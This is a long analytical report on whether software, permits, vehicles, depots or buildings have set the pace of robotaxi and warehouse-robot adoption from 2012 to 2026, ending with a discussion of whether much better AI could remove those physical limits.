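| San José and nearby areas | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 8 weeks |
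| San Diego, other new areas and the Ojai van | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6½ months |

The 2024 approval came just before Waymo's fastest growth, when its rides tripled between May and October. Each car was also giving more rides, so the fleet had some spare capacity, and the larger territory helped to use it. However, Waymo also opened San Francisco to anyone with its app that June, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

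The 2026 wait more clearly delayed a launch. Waymo told CBS News in November 2025 that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, and it opened there on 1 September, less than three weeks after the commission's approval. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys and that cities should have a say. The commission's staff ruled that both objections were about wider policy and outside the scope of the review. In May the staff asked Waymo for more information, including how it stops children from riding alone, and Waymo answered in two weeks.

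Waymo caused some of the delay itself. It had filed its earlier requests within nine days of the DMV's approval, but this time it took ten weeks. It may not have been ready, or may have seen no reason to hurry while it was still testing.

The same decision may partly explain why so many of Waymo's imported vans were not yet carrying riders. California has more than half of Waymo's cars, and until 14 August the company could not use the Ojai there for paid driverless rides. Most of the vans had arrived by then, many more than its other cities could probably use. But if approval had been the only obstacle, the fleet should have grown by far more than the 700 or so cars it gained between early September and November.

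### Software releases, depots and money

Waymo's recall filings also indicate how fast software updates reach its cars. The fix for towed vehicles took 23 days to reach every car, an update that reduced collisions with chains and gates took seven weeks, and an urgent fix for school buses took 12 days. Waymo releases software in stages in case a new version causes problems. These delays are short compared with the months it takes to open a depot, and no jump in fleet size followed a particular release.

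New software can also introduce faults. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo installed the fix across the fleet. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal regulators began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Copying the software to the cars took less than two weeks, but a year later it was still unclear whether Waymo had solved the problem.

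Such changes make a fleet's safety harder to prove. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas to estimate how much an insurer should rely on one city's record. The estimated weight on the city's own data was between 0.12 and 0.46, with the rest placed on experience elsewhere. Even the operator with the longest record therefore has too little data from any one city to judge its safety there using that data alone.

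Depots are the hardest input to test because Waymo does not publish when they opened or how many chargers they have. A shortage of chargers could explain why rides per car fell in 2026, but it would also leave cars parked. In the third quarter, Waymo's California cars drove more miles but gave fewer rides, so they had enough charge to drive around without passengers. A statewide shortage of chargers is therefore unlikely, though one city or district may still have had too few.

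Waymo had plenty of money, raising $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowing $5 billion in October. It still isn't clear that expansion is profitable. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The figures include other businesses, but losses on that scale give Waymo a reason to add cars only where it expects to fill them.

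### Tesla: factories and chargers without the fleet

Tesla's infrastructure has not made it the world's largest robotaxi operator, although it can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year and runs more than 70,000 fast-charging stalls. In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxi service could reach half the US population by the end of that year. At the end of the year it covered Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car that carried passengers. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, about 150 times Tesla's driverless total a month earlier.

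Regulation explains part of Tesla's slow start. Only Waymo has a deployment permit in California, according to the State Assembly's analysis, so Tesla's rides in the Bay Area need a human driver. But in Texas, which in 2025 allowed companies to carry passengers in driverless cars without a special state permit, Tesla still kept a monitor in its Austin cars for seven months. It presumably doubted that the software could manage alone and worried that a serious crash could end its robotaxi business, as had happened to Cruise.

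If Tesla's software becomes good enough to satisfy regulators in many states at once, its chargers and factories could let it add cars much faster than Waymo has. But its record so far is strong evidence that large factories and a charging network cannot make up for lagging software or approvals.

### China: cheaper cars and faster sites

Chinese operators have advantages in both cars and sites. Baidu said in 2024 that its RT6 robotaxi would cost about $28,000, less than a quarter of Morgan Stanley's estimate for a finished Ojai. The consultancy BCG expects arranging sites and service staff to take six months less in China than in the United States.

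Chinese robotaxi fleets have recently grown faster than Waymo's. Pony AI had about 960 robotaxis in November 2025 and 2,768 at the end of September 2026. WeRide went from nearly 750 to more than 2,300 in the year to October 2026. Both fleets doubled about every seven months. Over roughly the same period, Waymo's grew at a rate that would double it in about 23 months. Baidu rarely gives a fleet size, but its cars drove 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, which would take about 1,400 cars if each drove as far per day as Waymo's do in California.

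This supports the weak form of the claim, since operators with cheaper cars and faster site construction expanded sooner. But Waymo's fleet, with much more expensive cars, doubled in less than six months in 2025, when it was about the size of WeRide's today. Pony AI and WeRide may also slow down as they grow. If the price of cars and the speed of construction had been the main limits all along, Chinese fleets should by now be several times the size of Waymo's, but each is still smaller.

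Chinese operators also depend on officials, who approve driverless service city by city and set staffing rules. Even with cheap cars, operators need reliable software, as a failure that stalled nearly 100 of Baidu's cars in Wuhan in March 2026 showed. WeRide runs about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East without China's dense charging network. Gulf governments have welcomed the company, so its growth there may owe more to permission than to infrastructure.

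### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway service in the rest of the country too.

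Waymo had already tried to correct this fault. In April its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, including five on one day. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, some of them because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, installed new software from 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

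The fix did not last, and the eleven closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall came within months. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has set no date for its decision.

Waymo's freeway pause is the clearest recent case in which software was the limit. Waymo had the cars, chargers, maps and plenty of freeway riders, and more of these would not have restored freeway service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists only five areas that had the service (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), but they contain most of the fleet. If the pause explains all of the summer dip in California rides, it could reduce Waymo's rides in the state by up to a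 fifth.

Waymo's defenders can reasonably object that the regulator was the obstacle and the software was good enough. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. But the DMV was not judging the average trip. A car at motorway speed in a closed lane is a danger to people working on foot, and Waymo had repeated the mistake after saying it had fixed it. The department also left Waymo's city service alone, a much narrower response than the one it chose for Cruise in 2023. (California had adopted stricter oversight and enforcement rules in April, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced.)

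Better public infrastructure might have helped in some cases. If road agencies had published every closure in a form that cars could read, Waymo's cars would have known about the planned work in Phoenix before reaching the signs, but this would not have helped with unplanned closures.

Waymo has narrowed its service for other software reasons. After one of its cars entered a flooded road, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across 3,791 cars by 20 April 2026. NHTSA recorded this as a temporary measure while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy.

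### A verdict for each period

The evidence is strongest where one thing changed suddenly while the other inputs stayed about the same, as with Cruise's permits and the freeway ban, and weakest for 2024, when Waymo's territory, ridership and fleet all grew at the same time.

| Period | What most probably set the pace | Confidence | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | Software | High | Records showing that Waymo held back mainly because each car cost too much |
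| 2023, Cruise | Permits, after a software failure and a loss of trust | High for the permits, moderate for the reasons behind them | Little, since the cars and depots remained |
| 2024, Waymo | Approved and tested territory | Low | Evidence that cars or chargers were already scarce |
| Early 2025, Waymo | Finished cars | Moderate | Evidence that shorter trips, and not scarcity, raised rides per car |
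| 2026, Waymo | Freeway software and approvals in some places, demand or local capacity in others | High for freeways, low elsewhere | Opening dates and charger counts for depots |
| 2025–2026, Tesla | Software and the proof that it is safe | Moderate to high | A state that approves a large Tesla fleet and finds the cars waiting for depots |
| 2025–2026, Pony AI and WeRide | Cars and sites, within the areas officials allow | Low | Figures on idle cars and rejected permits |

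The lack of information about depots is the largest source of uncertainty. Axios found that companies compete for sites years before a launch, so a depot shortage could have kept Waymo's fleet in a city small without showing up in data on recalls, rides or permits. Such a shortage would make infrastructure a more important limit in 2024 and 2026, but it could not explain the small fleet before 2022, when Waymo had 82,000 cars available and used a few hundred.

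## Warehouse robots from 2012 to 2026: what sets the speed of adoption

Warehouses are a better test of the infrastructure claim than roads. A robotaxi company may be short of cars, permits, depots or public trust, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In a warehouse, one company usually controls the building, the robots and the work, and no road regulator has to approve each new area. The basic machine, the shelf carrier, has also worked commercially for well over a decade, so it should have spread quickly if AI were the only thing holding robots back.

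Warehouse owners still have to meet fire codes and workplace-safety rules. Much of the evidence comes from Amazon, which makes its own robots and has far more money than most operators.

### How the machines divide the work

Amazon opened its Shreveport warehouse in October 2024. It was the first to combine eight robotic systems in one building, according to *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024).

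Shelf-carrying robots do most of the moving. A Hercules robot, which can lift up to 1,250 pounds, slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item. Amazon says the robot finds its position by reading coded markers on the floor, and that only authorised specialists may enter the area where it drives. Before Amazon had such robots, its pickers walked 10 to 20 miles a day.

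Dense storage fits more goods into the same building. Shreveport's system, Sequoia, stores more than 30 million items in containers on several levels, and mobile robots bring the containers to workers at a comfortable height.

Robotic arms handle the goods. Sparrow picks single items out of containers, Robin lifts packed parcels off a conveyor, and Cardinal stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds in carts. Another mobile robot, Proteus, takes the carts to the loading dock, using sensors that let it drive among people.

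There are far more carriers than arms. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots but only thousands of arms that handle goods, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Arms were therefore less than 1% of the fleet.

### Amazon's robots since the purchase of Kiva

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made the shelf-carrying robots, for $775 million in 2012. It began using them in its own warehouses only in 2014, according to Business Insider's *Amazon is now using a whole lot more of the robots*. Kiva had supplied many other companies, but Amazon took the robots off the market, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Amazon now has 200,000 robots working in its warehouses*. One former customer, Quiet Logistics, responded by starting its own robot company, Locus Robotics. Kiva's former customers had suitable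 buildings and robots that worked, but they could no longer buy more.

The table uses Amazon's statements at the time. Business Insider reported those for the years up to 2016 (the 2016 figure is in *Amazon now has 45,000 robots in its warehouses*), and Fortune (2019) reported those for 2018 and 2019. The 2022 figure comes from Amazon's review of its first ten years with robots, and the millionth robot from the company's announcement, published by Field Technologies Online as *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). The doubling times use the same method as those for Waymo's fleet.

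| Date | Robots | Added per year since last count | Doubling time since last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 15,000 | – | – |
| September 2015 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 9 months |
| Late 2016 | 45,000 | 12,000 | 26 months |
| End of 2018 | About 100,000 | 28,000 | 21 months |
| December 2019 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 12 months |
| June 2022 | 520,000 | 128,000 | 22 months |
| June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 38 months |
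| October 2026 | Over 1 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones cover shelf carriers, while the million covers every type of robot and may include some that Amazon has since retired. If Amazon had kept adding 160,000 robots a year, it would have had about 1.2 million by October 2026. The figure of "over a million" given that month could mean that growth has stalled, or that Amazon has not updated a round number.

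Amazon has added more robots each year since 2016, but the fleet now takes much longer to double. Growth since about 2018 has mostly come from putting robots in more buildings. An undated Amazon page, apparently from 2018, lists 100,000 carriers in 26 of its 175 fulfilment centres, or about 3,800 per building. In 2025 Amazon had a million robots at more than 300 sites, or about 3,300 each. The number of robots rose tenfold, while the number of sites with robots rose more than elevenfold. Some of the newer sites only sort parcels and need fewer robots, so a typical fulfilment centre may have more robots than before.

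Amazon's position in 2018 is good evidence that physical infrastructure limits how fast robots spread. The company had a working robot, made it in its own factories and had used it for four years, yet about 85% of its fulfilment centres had none. But sometimes construction has been ahead of the robots. When Amazon began developing Hercules in 2014, new European warehouses were already under construction, and the engineers had to deliver the robot before those sites opened. Amazon installed it in six of them within three months in 2017.

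### The plan to copy Shreveport

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post by apicciano, reproduces an October 2025 New York Times report on internal Amazon documents about automation. According to the report, Amazon's Shreveport warehouse employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have needed without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. If the warehouse's roughly 2,000 employees were three-quarters of the number it would otherwise have needed, the 2026 target was about 1,300.

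The Times reported 1,000 robots at Shreveport, but Amazon says thousands of mobile robots work with its storage system. If Amazon is right, Shreveport has more robots per technician than the Times's figures imply.

Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Virginia's governor announced the first, in Virginia Beach, in 2023, and Amazon opened it in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*. Forty sites in a little over three years is about 12 a year. At that pace, Amazon would need another two decades to bring the rest of its 300 robotic sites up to the same standard, even though it is one of the world's richest companies and already has the design. It could speed up, and it won't convert every site, since some do different work.

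The documents also contain an estimate that automation would let Amazon avoid hiring 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. If each of the 40 copies saved 1,300 jobs, they would account for only 52,000 of that total. The rest would have to come from older warehouses, other kinds of site and software, so the estimate may be optimistic.

Amazon told the Times that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It told Gizmodo that they appeared to reflect one team's perspective. The team that builds the robots has a reason to promise a lot, so the 40 sites are best read as an ambition.

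Delivery stations, where workers sort parcels for the vans, are much further behind. They remain mostly manual, according to GeekWire, which discusses a Business Insider report on Project Tetromino, Amazon's reported plan to automate them. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026) describes a $103 million pilot in 2028, five stations in 2029 at about $85 million each and ten more in 2030. The new stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as today's. Amazon said the details were inaccurate and did not reflect its current plans. Even on that schedule, Amazon would have only 16 automated stations by the end of 2030, out of hundreds. The slow start makes sense because an operator would want to learn from the first site of an untested design before paying for fifteen more.

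### What a building needs

Floor flatness matters because a slope under the wheels shifts the top of a load sideways, and the shift grows with height. Amazon's highest shelf compartments are about 2.4 metres up. A floor that slopes by 3 millimetres over a metre moves those compartments sideways by about 7 millimetres, and would move the top of a 12-metre rack by 36. Cracks and worn joints are also a problem for small wheels under heavy loads. Grinding or resurfacing a floor is routine work, but the owner has to clear the area first.

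Clear height is the distance from the floor to the lowest beam, pipe or light. Many new American warehouses have 11 or 12 metres, and older ones often have 7 or 8. Tall racks and dense storage systems can hold more stock in a taller building. Robots that carry shelves can't use the extra height, because their shelves are barely taller than a person, so Amazon stacks several robot floors inside a tall building. Its Shreveport warehouse has five floors. An old single-storey building may lack both the height and the foundations for this.

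Fire protection can be hard to upgrade. Dense storage packs plastic containers so closely that water from ceiling sprinklers may not reach a fire deep inside the stack. The owner may need sprinklers within the racks, larger pipes and a bigger water tank, and the insurer will want to approve the design. In February 2019, a fire that began at a robot charging point destroyed the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England.

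Mobile robots need little power, but conveyors, sorting machines and arms add to the load. Mobile robots also need good wireless coverage, because central software assigns their jobs. Metal racks and stock weaken the signal, so engineers have to test it with the shelves full. A robot that loses its connection in a narrow lane has to stop and holds up the robots behind it.

### Connecting the robots to the warehouse's software

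A warehouse management system records where the stock is and which orders are due. A control system runs machines such as conveyors and sorters. A warehouse execution system sits between the two and schedules the release of jobs, so that 500 parcels don't arrive at once at a packing station that can handle 100.

Connecting a new robot to all three takes time even if the robot works perfectly. Engineers have to agree on the messages the systems exchange, and staff have to correct the records of each product's size and weight, because a container that looks half empty in the database may be full. The team then tests what happens when a barcode is unreadable, an item is missing or a customer cancels an order halfway through. Usually one area switches over first. Stoppages continue after launch. Del Rey's tour of Amazon's warehouse near Nashville started late because one of the warehouse's robotic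 systems was down.

Most warehouse operators hire a specialist, called a system integrator, to install automation. L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation's Next Act*, based on a 2026 survey of 200 warehouse automation decision-makers, finds that integrators have become the main way operators buy automation. A shortage of experienced integrators would therefore delay projects at many warehouses at once.

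### New buildings and retrofits

A company that builds a new warehouse can choose its floor, height and column positions, and has no orders to fulfil there during construction. But it needs land, permits and a lot of money. eWeek's *Inside Amazon’s $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (2026) describes a planned Australian site of 150,000 square metres that should handle more than 125 million packages a year. In June 2026 Amazon said it would invest €10 billion in its European fulfilment network, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). At the Australian site's price of $536 million, that would pay for only about 20 such buildings, and some of the money is for modernising existing centres.

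A retrofit avoids the search for land and permits for a new site, but contractors have to work while the warehouse keeps filling orders. If an operator converts a warehouse in five equal zones, each taking three months, it has a fifth less space while work is under way. Online retailers also avoid major changes before Christmas, so if work starts in January and pauses from October to December, the 15 months of work take 18. Converting half the building at once would be faster, but few operators could spare that much capacity.

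Amazon is retrofitting a warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, that was five years old in 2025 and already outdated. It had roughly 4,000 workers. Amazon projected that after the retrofit the warehouse would process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, or up to 57% more items per worker. Amazon told the Times that the final headcount could change and that it planned no layoffs there. It expects to shrink the workforce as people leave, so the labour savings may come after the robots are installed.

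Retrofits matter most outside Amazon. L.E.K. finds that smaller retrofits and upgrades to existing sites account for 65% to 70% of annual spending on warehouse automation, and estimates that existing warehouses cover more than 20 billion square feet. Putting robots in every new warehouse would still leave most warehouse space unchanged for many years.

Installation can take many years after a customer signs, as with the American supplier Symbotic. Its systems store and move whole cases of goods, which are much easier for robots to grip than loose items. In 2022 Walmart agreed to install them in all 42 of its regional distribution centres, over eight years or more. Symbotic reported revenue of about $2.2 billion for the year to September 2025 and a backlog of $22.5 billion, or about ten years of work at that rate. The backlog somewhat overstates outside demand, because a large part of it comes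 from GreenBox, a joint venture that Symbotic partly owns. Walmart may also prefer to spread the cost. But the robots' ability is unlikely to explain the wait, since Walmart had used the system for years before the 2022 agreement.

Weak demand can also limit adoption. In November 2025 Kroger, an American supermarket chain, decided to close three of the automated grocery warehouses that Ocado had equipped for it, and took a charge of about $2.6 billion. The buildings and robots were in place, but the online grocery business there did not earn enough to justify them.

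### How far automation has spread

Estimates of the share of warehouses with robots vary with the definition, because many surveys measure how automated a building is and count conveyors as automation. The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses were manual, 5% were automated, and the other 15% used conveyors and similar equipment. L.E.K. Consulting rates warehouses from 0 to 4. A level 2 warehouse has some mechanical support, such as conveyors, level 3 adds automated storage, and a level 4 warehouse has almost no operators.

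| Average building size | 2022 | 2025 | Expected in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 square feet | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 to 1 million square feet | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Over 1 million square feet | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The average across all sizes was 2.04 in 2025, so a typical building in the survey had conveyors and few robots. The average for warehouses in general is probably lower, because L.E.K. surveyed people who buy automation. Their forecasts are probably too high as well. They expect small and midsize buildings to gain twice as much by 2028 as they did in the previous three years, and the largest to start rising again after no change.

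More than 80% of the operators said automation paid for itself in under two years, although L.E.K. puts the average for software at 2.25 years. With returns like that, we would expect faster adoption if price were the main obstacle. Slow building work and a shortage of integrators would explain the slower adoption. A simpler explanation would be that owners first automate the warehouses where it pays best, and automating the rest would earn less.

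### Whether the robots could pick well enough

The main alternative to the infrastructure explanation is that warehouses have few robots because robots still handle objects badly, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Karen Weise, who reported on Amazon's Shreveport warehouse for the New York Times, told NPR that large parts of the building had almost no people, but that many people still worked where robots had struggled to do the job efficiently or consistently (WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025)).

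Amazon's newest arm, Vulcan, has force sensors and picks from crowded shelf compartments that are too high or too low for a person to reach comfortably. Between January and March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. However, for about 19.4% of requests the software found no way to pick the item and passed the job to a person. If the 5,157 attempts were all the remaining requests, Vulcan picked about 73% of all requested items. Each failure can send the whole shelf unit on an extra trip to a human worker, which adds to the traffic on the floor.

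Amazon has also dropped at least one system soon after presenting it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) described Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms at one station. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology. It gave no reason, so poor picking, high cost and awkward installation are all possible. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2026 that the company was still in the early stages of using robots and would keep working on grasping, among other things.

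Software has also improved robots that were already in place. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that Amazon trained a model on Robin's past picks to predict which grip would work, and that its success rate was 93.73%, against 92.28% for the best conventional method. That is 19% fewer failures, or about 16,500 fewer over the million or so picks in the study. Amazon also expected DeepFleet, a model that directs robot traffic, to cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. If carriers did nothing but travel, this would be equivalent to adding about 110,000 robots, or eight months' growth at the 2022–2025 rate.

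The number of suitable buildings fits the slow spread of shelf-carrying robots better than poor grasping does, because a worker at the station does the picking. For robot arms, ability was probably the main limit until recently. ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots* reported in November 2024 that Robin, an arm that handles packed parcels, was working in dozens of warehouses, while Amazon was still testing its other new systems or had not deployed them widely.

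The two limits also affect each other. In its old warehouses, Amazon kept products in towers of fabric-fronted compartments, and a person had to reach in and feel around for the item. Replacing the towers with Sequoia, which stores products in containers, was the biggest single change in the redesign, according to *The Robots Fueling Amazon's Automation*. Arms can pick from containers more easily, so part of the construction work makes up for what the arms can't do. If arms could pick reliably from the old towers, the warehouses would need much less rebuilding.

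Amazon planned to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and is setting up new robot production sites in Austin, Texas, and Greenwood, Indiana. Its Vulcan robot started work in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025, and Amazon expects to expand its use in 2027. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that two-year gap is due to the robot's skill, because Amazon is improving the software while it prepares the buildings.

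## Would better AI remove the physical constraints?

Robotaxis and warehouse robots have spread while AI improved gradually, so their history can't settle what would happen if AI became much better overnight. On the strong form of the infrastructure claim, the machines would still spread at about the same speed. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Every machine at work needs physical inputs, such as a body, electricity, repairs and a place prepared for it.
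2. Nobody can copy those inputs the way they copy software.
3. The supply of the inputs grows only as fast as construction, tooling and permits allow.
4. Better AI does not speed up that growth much.

If all four premises are true, infrastructure seems to determine how fast robots and self-driving vehicles spread, however capable the AI is. But this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that operators already make full use of the inputs they have. A company with 1,000 idle cars can put them to work without building anything, so better AI could help it a great deal even if all four premises hold.

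### More work from each machine

The objection to the first premise is that the same machines can do very different amounts of work, even though each car needs a battery and somewhere to charge it. Waymo's average has ranged from 11 to 24 paid rides per car per day. If its 4,488 cars rose from the recent average of 16 back to 24, they would provide about 750,000 rides a week instead of 500,000. Better software could help by predicting where riders will be and by bringing back freeway trips.

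Better software can also let a cheaper machine do the job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk magazine, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines having many cheap, reliable humanoid robots with poor hands. He thinks they could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

These gains are limited, however. A car spends several hours a day at the depot, and few people want rides at four in the morning. Waymo's cars have never come close to the 50 trips a day that the company once expected. Higher use might therefore double or triple the work a fleet does, but only once, and going from a few thousand robotaxis to a few million would take a thousandfold increase.

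### A perfect driver, released tonight

Suppose somebody released free software tonight that could drive any suitably equipped car without making a mistake. Commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025), an essay about how fast robots could multiply, one reader argued that human-level AI would make Tesla's whole fleet driverless at once, because Tesla is short of AI, not cars. The table shows roughly how many vehicles could run such software.

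| Vehicles | How many | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis of Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide | About 9,500 | Nothing |
| Teslas with the newer computer | About 5 million | A software update |
| Teslas with the older computer | About 3.5 million | A new computer, or a perfect driver small enough for the old one |
| Nearly all other vehicles | About 1.5 billion | Sensors, a computer and often backup brakes and steering |

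Robotaxi companies would gain mainly by running their cars in more places with fewer remote staff. Private Teslas would bring the bigger change. Tesla has sold more than 1.6 million cars a year with the newer computer since 2023, which gives the estimate of five million. If one owner in ten hired out the car when it would otherwise be parked, and each car gave nine rides a day, they would provide over 30 million rides a week, more than 60 times Waymo's total.

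These cars would also need less new infrastructure, because many owners already have a parking space and a home charger. A 7 kW charger running for eight hours adds enough energy for about 160 miles. Owners could also clean the cars themselves. The slow search for depot sites would limit such a fleet much less than it limits Waymo.

Older Teslas show how far software can stretch existing hardware. According to 刘 (2026), in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？*, Elon Musk admitted in April 2026 that their computer, Hardware 3, moves data to and from memory at an eighth of its successor's speed and cannot run the full unsupervised software. In June, Tesla began sending these cars a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. The cars gained features such as automatic parking but still need human supervision.

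Owners want to know whether Tesla will replace the computers for free, but the company skipped that question on its October earnings call (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If each replacement took a technician two hours, replacing the computers in 3.5 million cars would take seven million hours, or nearly two years for 2,000 technicians.

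Most other vehicles would need replacing. Carmakers build about 90 million vehicles a year, so replacing 1.5 billion would take about 17 years, even if every new one could run the software from tomorrow. Very few lorries have the necessary equipment, so road freight would change much more slowly than private driving.

Regulators would also have no way of knowing at first that the driver was perfect, but a large existing fleet would again help. 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), a Chinese business site's report on Tesla's December shareholder meeting, puts the number of paying users of Tesla's driving software at 1.7 million. If each let the software drive 15 miles a day, they would cover about 750 million miles in a month. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about nine deaths over that distance, so a perfect driver would stand out within a few months. Some states might still take a year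 or more to change their rules.

The strong form of the claim therefore fails for cars in the first year or two. If regulators allowed it, new software in existing cars would add far more driverless cars than factories could. After that, growth would depend on building new vehicles, so the limit would be physical again.

### What money and urgency can do

Almost by definition, supply grows only as fast as construction, tooling and permits allow, so the dispute is about how fast that is. Money and urgency can speed it up. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in eight months, and wartime governments roughly doubled the growth of arms production.

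Companies can also build capacity before the AI is ready, so that they don't have to wait for it later. According to 每经网, Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid on a line in Fremont that it wants to reach a million robots a year, and has begun building a second humanoid factory in Austin. Yet Musk expects volume production only around the last quarter of 2027, and the first deliveries to other companies around the end of that year. Denain and Rivière also estimate that the world's present output of precision reducers could support only half a million humanoids a year. Tesla's suppliers would have to expand early as well, and given Musk's past forecasts, they may prefer to wait for firm orders.

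Mines are a harder case. One of the essay's critics on the forum LessWrong cited global averages of more than a decade to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. The essay's authors replied that a slow step need not slow everything else. They argued that if a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, builders can start now on eight times today's mining capacity.

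The reply's arithmetic is sound, but somebody has to pay for eight times the capacity long before anyone needs the metal. The critic expected interest rates to soar in an AI boom, which would make the capacity harder to finance, while the paper forecast that revenues would soar too. If investors doubted that the boom would last, a lack of mining capacity would probably hold it back.

### Why office work alone is not enough

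Better AI could shorten construction by doing the design, paperwork and planning faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a depot takes three years, half of which is office work. If AI does the office work ten times as fast, the depot still takes about 20 months. If AI and robots together speed up 90% of the work tenfold, it takes less than seven months.

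The premise that better AI doesn't speed up supply much is therefore plausible while AI does only office work, but much less so if AI can also pour concrete, grind gears and install transformers.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by their research group, Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how better AI could remove the physical constraints. They expect this to happen in three stages, though they call the essay a rough research note.

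In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear sensors such as phones with cameras and microphones. The AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make each worker about twice as productive, that better management could triple a firm's output, and that office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the workforce. They multiply these gains to get a factor of 12, which they round to ten.

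In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories run by AI make more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. The first estimate starts with American manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and machinery. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to reproduce themselves. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

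Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years, because the robots would soon need new factories and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would do the work of human engineers and managers. But the same appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings in the real world. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

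Growth would then accelerate, because robots become cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger structures. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

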